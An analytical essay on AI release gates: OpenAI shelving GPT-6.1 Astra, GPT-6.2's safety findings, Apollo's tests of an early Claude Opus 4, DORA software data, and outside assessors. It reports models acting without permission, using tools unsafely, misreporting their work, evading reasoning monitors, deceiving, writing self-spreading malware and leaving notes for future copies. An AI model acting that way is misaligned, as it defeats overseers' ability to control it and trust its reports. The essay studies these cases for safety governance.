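In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The company had built the model to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. The team also found that it misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen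 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

The model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If the retailer's assistant can't open an order record, for example, it might give up, ask a member of staff, or use a password it found in an old message. Training that rewards finished tasks discourages giving up but may encourage using the password. A release criterion based only on completed tasks could therefore have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra.

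Jain explained the decision by telling the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work. The press reports do not name the person who made the decision or give the scores the model needed, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or managers used their judgement. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said there must be a way to determine how companies make such choices. Still, OpenAI had a launch month in mind and gave it up, which is good evidence that test results can stop a release.

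### The evidence for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the main safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agents at work. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

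That second finding is awkward because inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may still report its work more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, but the quoted findings compare it only with GPT-6. They support the claim that OpenAI avoided a general decline in its agents' behaviour, but they don't show that it fixed both faults it had announced.

The comparison also depends on how safe GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI tested that model on very hard hacking tasks, in a simulated environment where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, which involve tampering with software that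 other people will install. Given these mixed results, a score similar to GPT-6 Astra's is only moderately reassuring.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that unchanged scores may hide a decline because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

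OpenAI also relied on safeguards around the model. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and limited a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users. The tests changed this release too, though they didn't stop it. When they showed that the new models were easier to talk into breaking their rules, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.

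Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove its cause. Tests of both faults written after the retraining and run on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would be better evidence that they were fixed.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Outside testers have also advised against a release. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of the model, internally or externally, because Apollo's tests found that it often deceived people when deception served its goals. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

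Anthropic attributed much of this to a fault that made the early version follow harmful instructions too readily, and said it had largely fixed the fault before releasing a later version. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo acknowledged that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

This case is weaker evidence for gates than the GPT-6.1 case. Developers normally replace early versions during training, so Anthropic might never have released this one even if Apollo had found nothing. Apollo also had only an advisory role. Its findings gave Anthropic a strong reason to check the repair, but Anthropic decided whether the repaired model was good enough.

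Gates more often change the conditions of a release than stop it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of its development, strengthened the safeguards and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. The model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, which helps explain why OpenAI also restricted access and monitored use.

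### Why a stopped release can't show how much harm was avoided

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1. He compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said outsiders can't tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. Even OpenAI can only estimate this, because it never released the model to the public.

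A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two companies each review 20 releases, stop six and approve 14, and one approved release later causes serious harm. Their gates could have performed very differently:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions stopped | 3 | 0 |
| Safe versions stopped | 3 | 6 |
| Dangerous versions released | 1 | 1 |
| Safe versions released | 13 | 13 |

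Suppose Company A's gate stops three of four dangerous versions, while Company B's gate stops none and delays six safe ones. Their records look identical to outsiders because nobody sees what the stopped versions would have done.

A company can better estimate what its approval gate prevents by keeping the versions it rejects and testing them further. OpenAI could use its method for simulating deployment to replay recent conversations, with GPT-6.1 Astra writing the replies, and forecast how often the model would have misreported its work. It could check how reliable that forecast is by making another for GPT-6.2 and comparing it with how that model behaves in real use. OpenAI could then estimate how many bad replies the gate prevented, but not how many would have harmed anyone.

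Another comparison is between versions that narrowly passed and versions that narrowly failed but were released under an exception. If the second group causes no more trouble than the first, the limit may be in the wrong place. A company that grants few exceptions would need years to collect enough cases, and the comparison would be misleading if managers grant exceptions only when they have other reasons to think a version is safe.

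### Evidence from ordinary software

Software companies release changes far more often than AI developers release models, so researchers can compare many teams. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and operate software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed four years of its surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations.

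Respondents chose between four descriptions of their approval process: a manager or board outside the team approved every change, a manager or board outside the team approved only high-risk changes, team members reviewed each other's changes, or there was no approval process. They also reported how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a problem that needed repair.

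Teams that needed outside approval for every change released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with heavyweight outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

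The surveys don't prove that outside approval is useless. DORA recruited participants through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the respondents weren't a random sample. They reported their own failure rates, and they may have known little about the approval process beyond the delay it caused.

Teams with worse problems may also be more likely to adopt outside approval. Suppose one team's changes fail 20% of the time and another's fail 10%. The first team introduces an approval board, which cuts its rate to 10%. A survey taken afterwards would find the same failure rate with and without a board, so it would not show the improvement. Only a comparison over time, or a trial that assigned approval processes at random, could rule out this kind of distortion.

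Still, an outside board might achieve little if its members approve dozens of changes a week from short descriptions, because they are unlikely to notice a fault that the programmers missed. Waiting for approval can also encourage a team to combine many changes into one large release, which makes the cause of any failure harder to find. These findings support leaving tier 1 changes to automated tests and a colleague's review, and reserving outside approvers for changes that could cause serious harm.

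### What a staged rollout can limit

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to computers running its software. A bug in its automated checker had let the file pass. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later promised to send such updates out in stages. A first stage of 1% might have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines, because crashes at startup are an obvious sign of failure.

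AI systems often fail in less obvious ways. Some users of the sycophantic GPT-4o update liked its answers and returned more often, so the company's usual measures looked good. At the retailer, a first stage limited to 1% of conversations would cover about 1,000 in two weeks. A harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in that stage (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and staff would still have to recognise it.

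A large chatbot has the opposite problem. With 500 million weekly users, a release to 1% of them exposes five million people to the update. If the update gives one in 100,000 of them dangerous advice, about 50 would receive it in the first week. The developer would have enough cases to detect the fault, but some of those people might already have followed the advice.

Teams may also take time to act on a warning. When OpenAI's research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September 2026, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. A rollback can't undo an attack that an agent has already completed.

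DORA's results therefore apply best to changes whose failures are easy to see and undo, such as a fault in the retailer's chat window. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, quick recovery is a poor substitute for testing before release. The surveys don't show whether approval makes such releases safer, because the failures they counted were mostly degraded services and faulty updates.

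### Short tests and commercial pressure

A gate is less useful when testers have too little time. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate some recent models, down from several months. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up tests for known problems, but searching for unfamiliar ones still takes time.

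Commercial pressure tempts developers to shorten tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the new model beats Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

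This timing doesn't prove that OpenAI released the model too early. The company faced similar competition in September, when it held GPT-6.1 back. But a second cancellation would have been more expensive than the first, and the people deciding on the release would have known that.

Reviewers need enough independence to resist such pressure. At OpenAI, executives appoint the safety advisers and can overrule them. Reviewers may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi warns that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from sharing information with outside assessors. A company has to protect some secrets, but it can state in advance which safety information staff may share and with whom.

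### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company can also weaken a gate by changing its rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the next week, a pause may delay the danger by only a week, and the company that paused may lose customers and influence. But every developer can make this argument against pausing, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. A company's promise to pause is also least useful if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes difficult.

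Anthropic published its reasons, so outsiders can dispute those reasons, and it later chose to delay a training run anyway. But without the commitment, outsiders have less basis for saying Anthropic has broken its word.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over its testing of advanced models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state accuses the company of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance. California wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its violations.

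California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. His office alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

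The reply is partly right, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. The companies could have faced an unusually difficult technical problem, or taken too little care under the same commercial pressure. Internal approval records would help distinguish these explanations by showing what the people who authorised the tests knew about the risks.

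Those records are still mostly private. The Vanguard USA quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegations.

If the state wins, a court order could make some of OpenAI's testing rules legally binding, so the company couldn't remove them by editing a policy. But the suit also challenges the company's public assurances about safe testing, so it could encourage vaguer promises, as SB 53 may.

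State officials also face commercial pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but a state that depends on two companies for much of its new investment has a reason to be lenient with them.

### How twelve companies' safety frameworks scored

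Researchers can check a company's written rules without seeing its private records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria include whether a company says how much risk it will accept, whether it links a measured danger to a required level of protection, and whether it commits to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve that protection.

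The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score using the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

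The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Other industries have these arrangements, so companies don't need a scientific advance to adopt them.

Many frameworks also leave it unclear when a gate must close. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Some measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

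A low score doesn't establish that a company behaves unsafely, because the researchers judged only documents. A company may test more carefully than it promises or fail to do what it has written. The researchers scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and the scoring required subjective judgement. The ideal they used came from earlier work that three of them co-wrote, and someone with different priorities might weight the criteria differently. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

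The study is more useful as a list of missing rules than as a ranking of safety. For example, a company can compare its framework with a peer's and add a named risk officer or a published limit. Outsiders would still need access to the company's records to check whether staff follow the rules.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitment to accept independent assessments, which it made under September's White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government. OpenAI promised the assessors access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some of its researchers, where their work requires it.

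The table summarises the tasks and terms described by thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed |
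| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms show the value and limits of this access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that evidence was missing but might not know what it was.

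Critics say OpenAI promised more. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. But the assessors cannot read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. None of the four projects is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the agreements a reasonable first step.

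The three dismissed safety researchers criticized the structure more harshly, arguing that it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, despite Altman's pledge. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, but they know better than most critics where relevant evidence might be.

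When OpenAI announced the agreements, it said it had developed the terms with input from the assessors. It said it wanted to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and that the industry had not yet standardised such arrangements. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict access to models that could help criminals break into computers. That reason is less convincing for old approval records, which assessors could read but not copy on a secure computer. thezvi notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's September pledge.

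The assessors' independence also depends on their other dealings with the company. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor that hopes for a takeover or another contract has reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence, but its work here looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an audit.

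The assessors can investigate and report, but OpenAI decides which models to release. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. If Transluce can compare the results with the approvals that followed, it could check whether bad scores led to delays, new conditions or exceptions.
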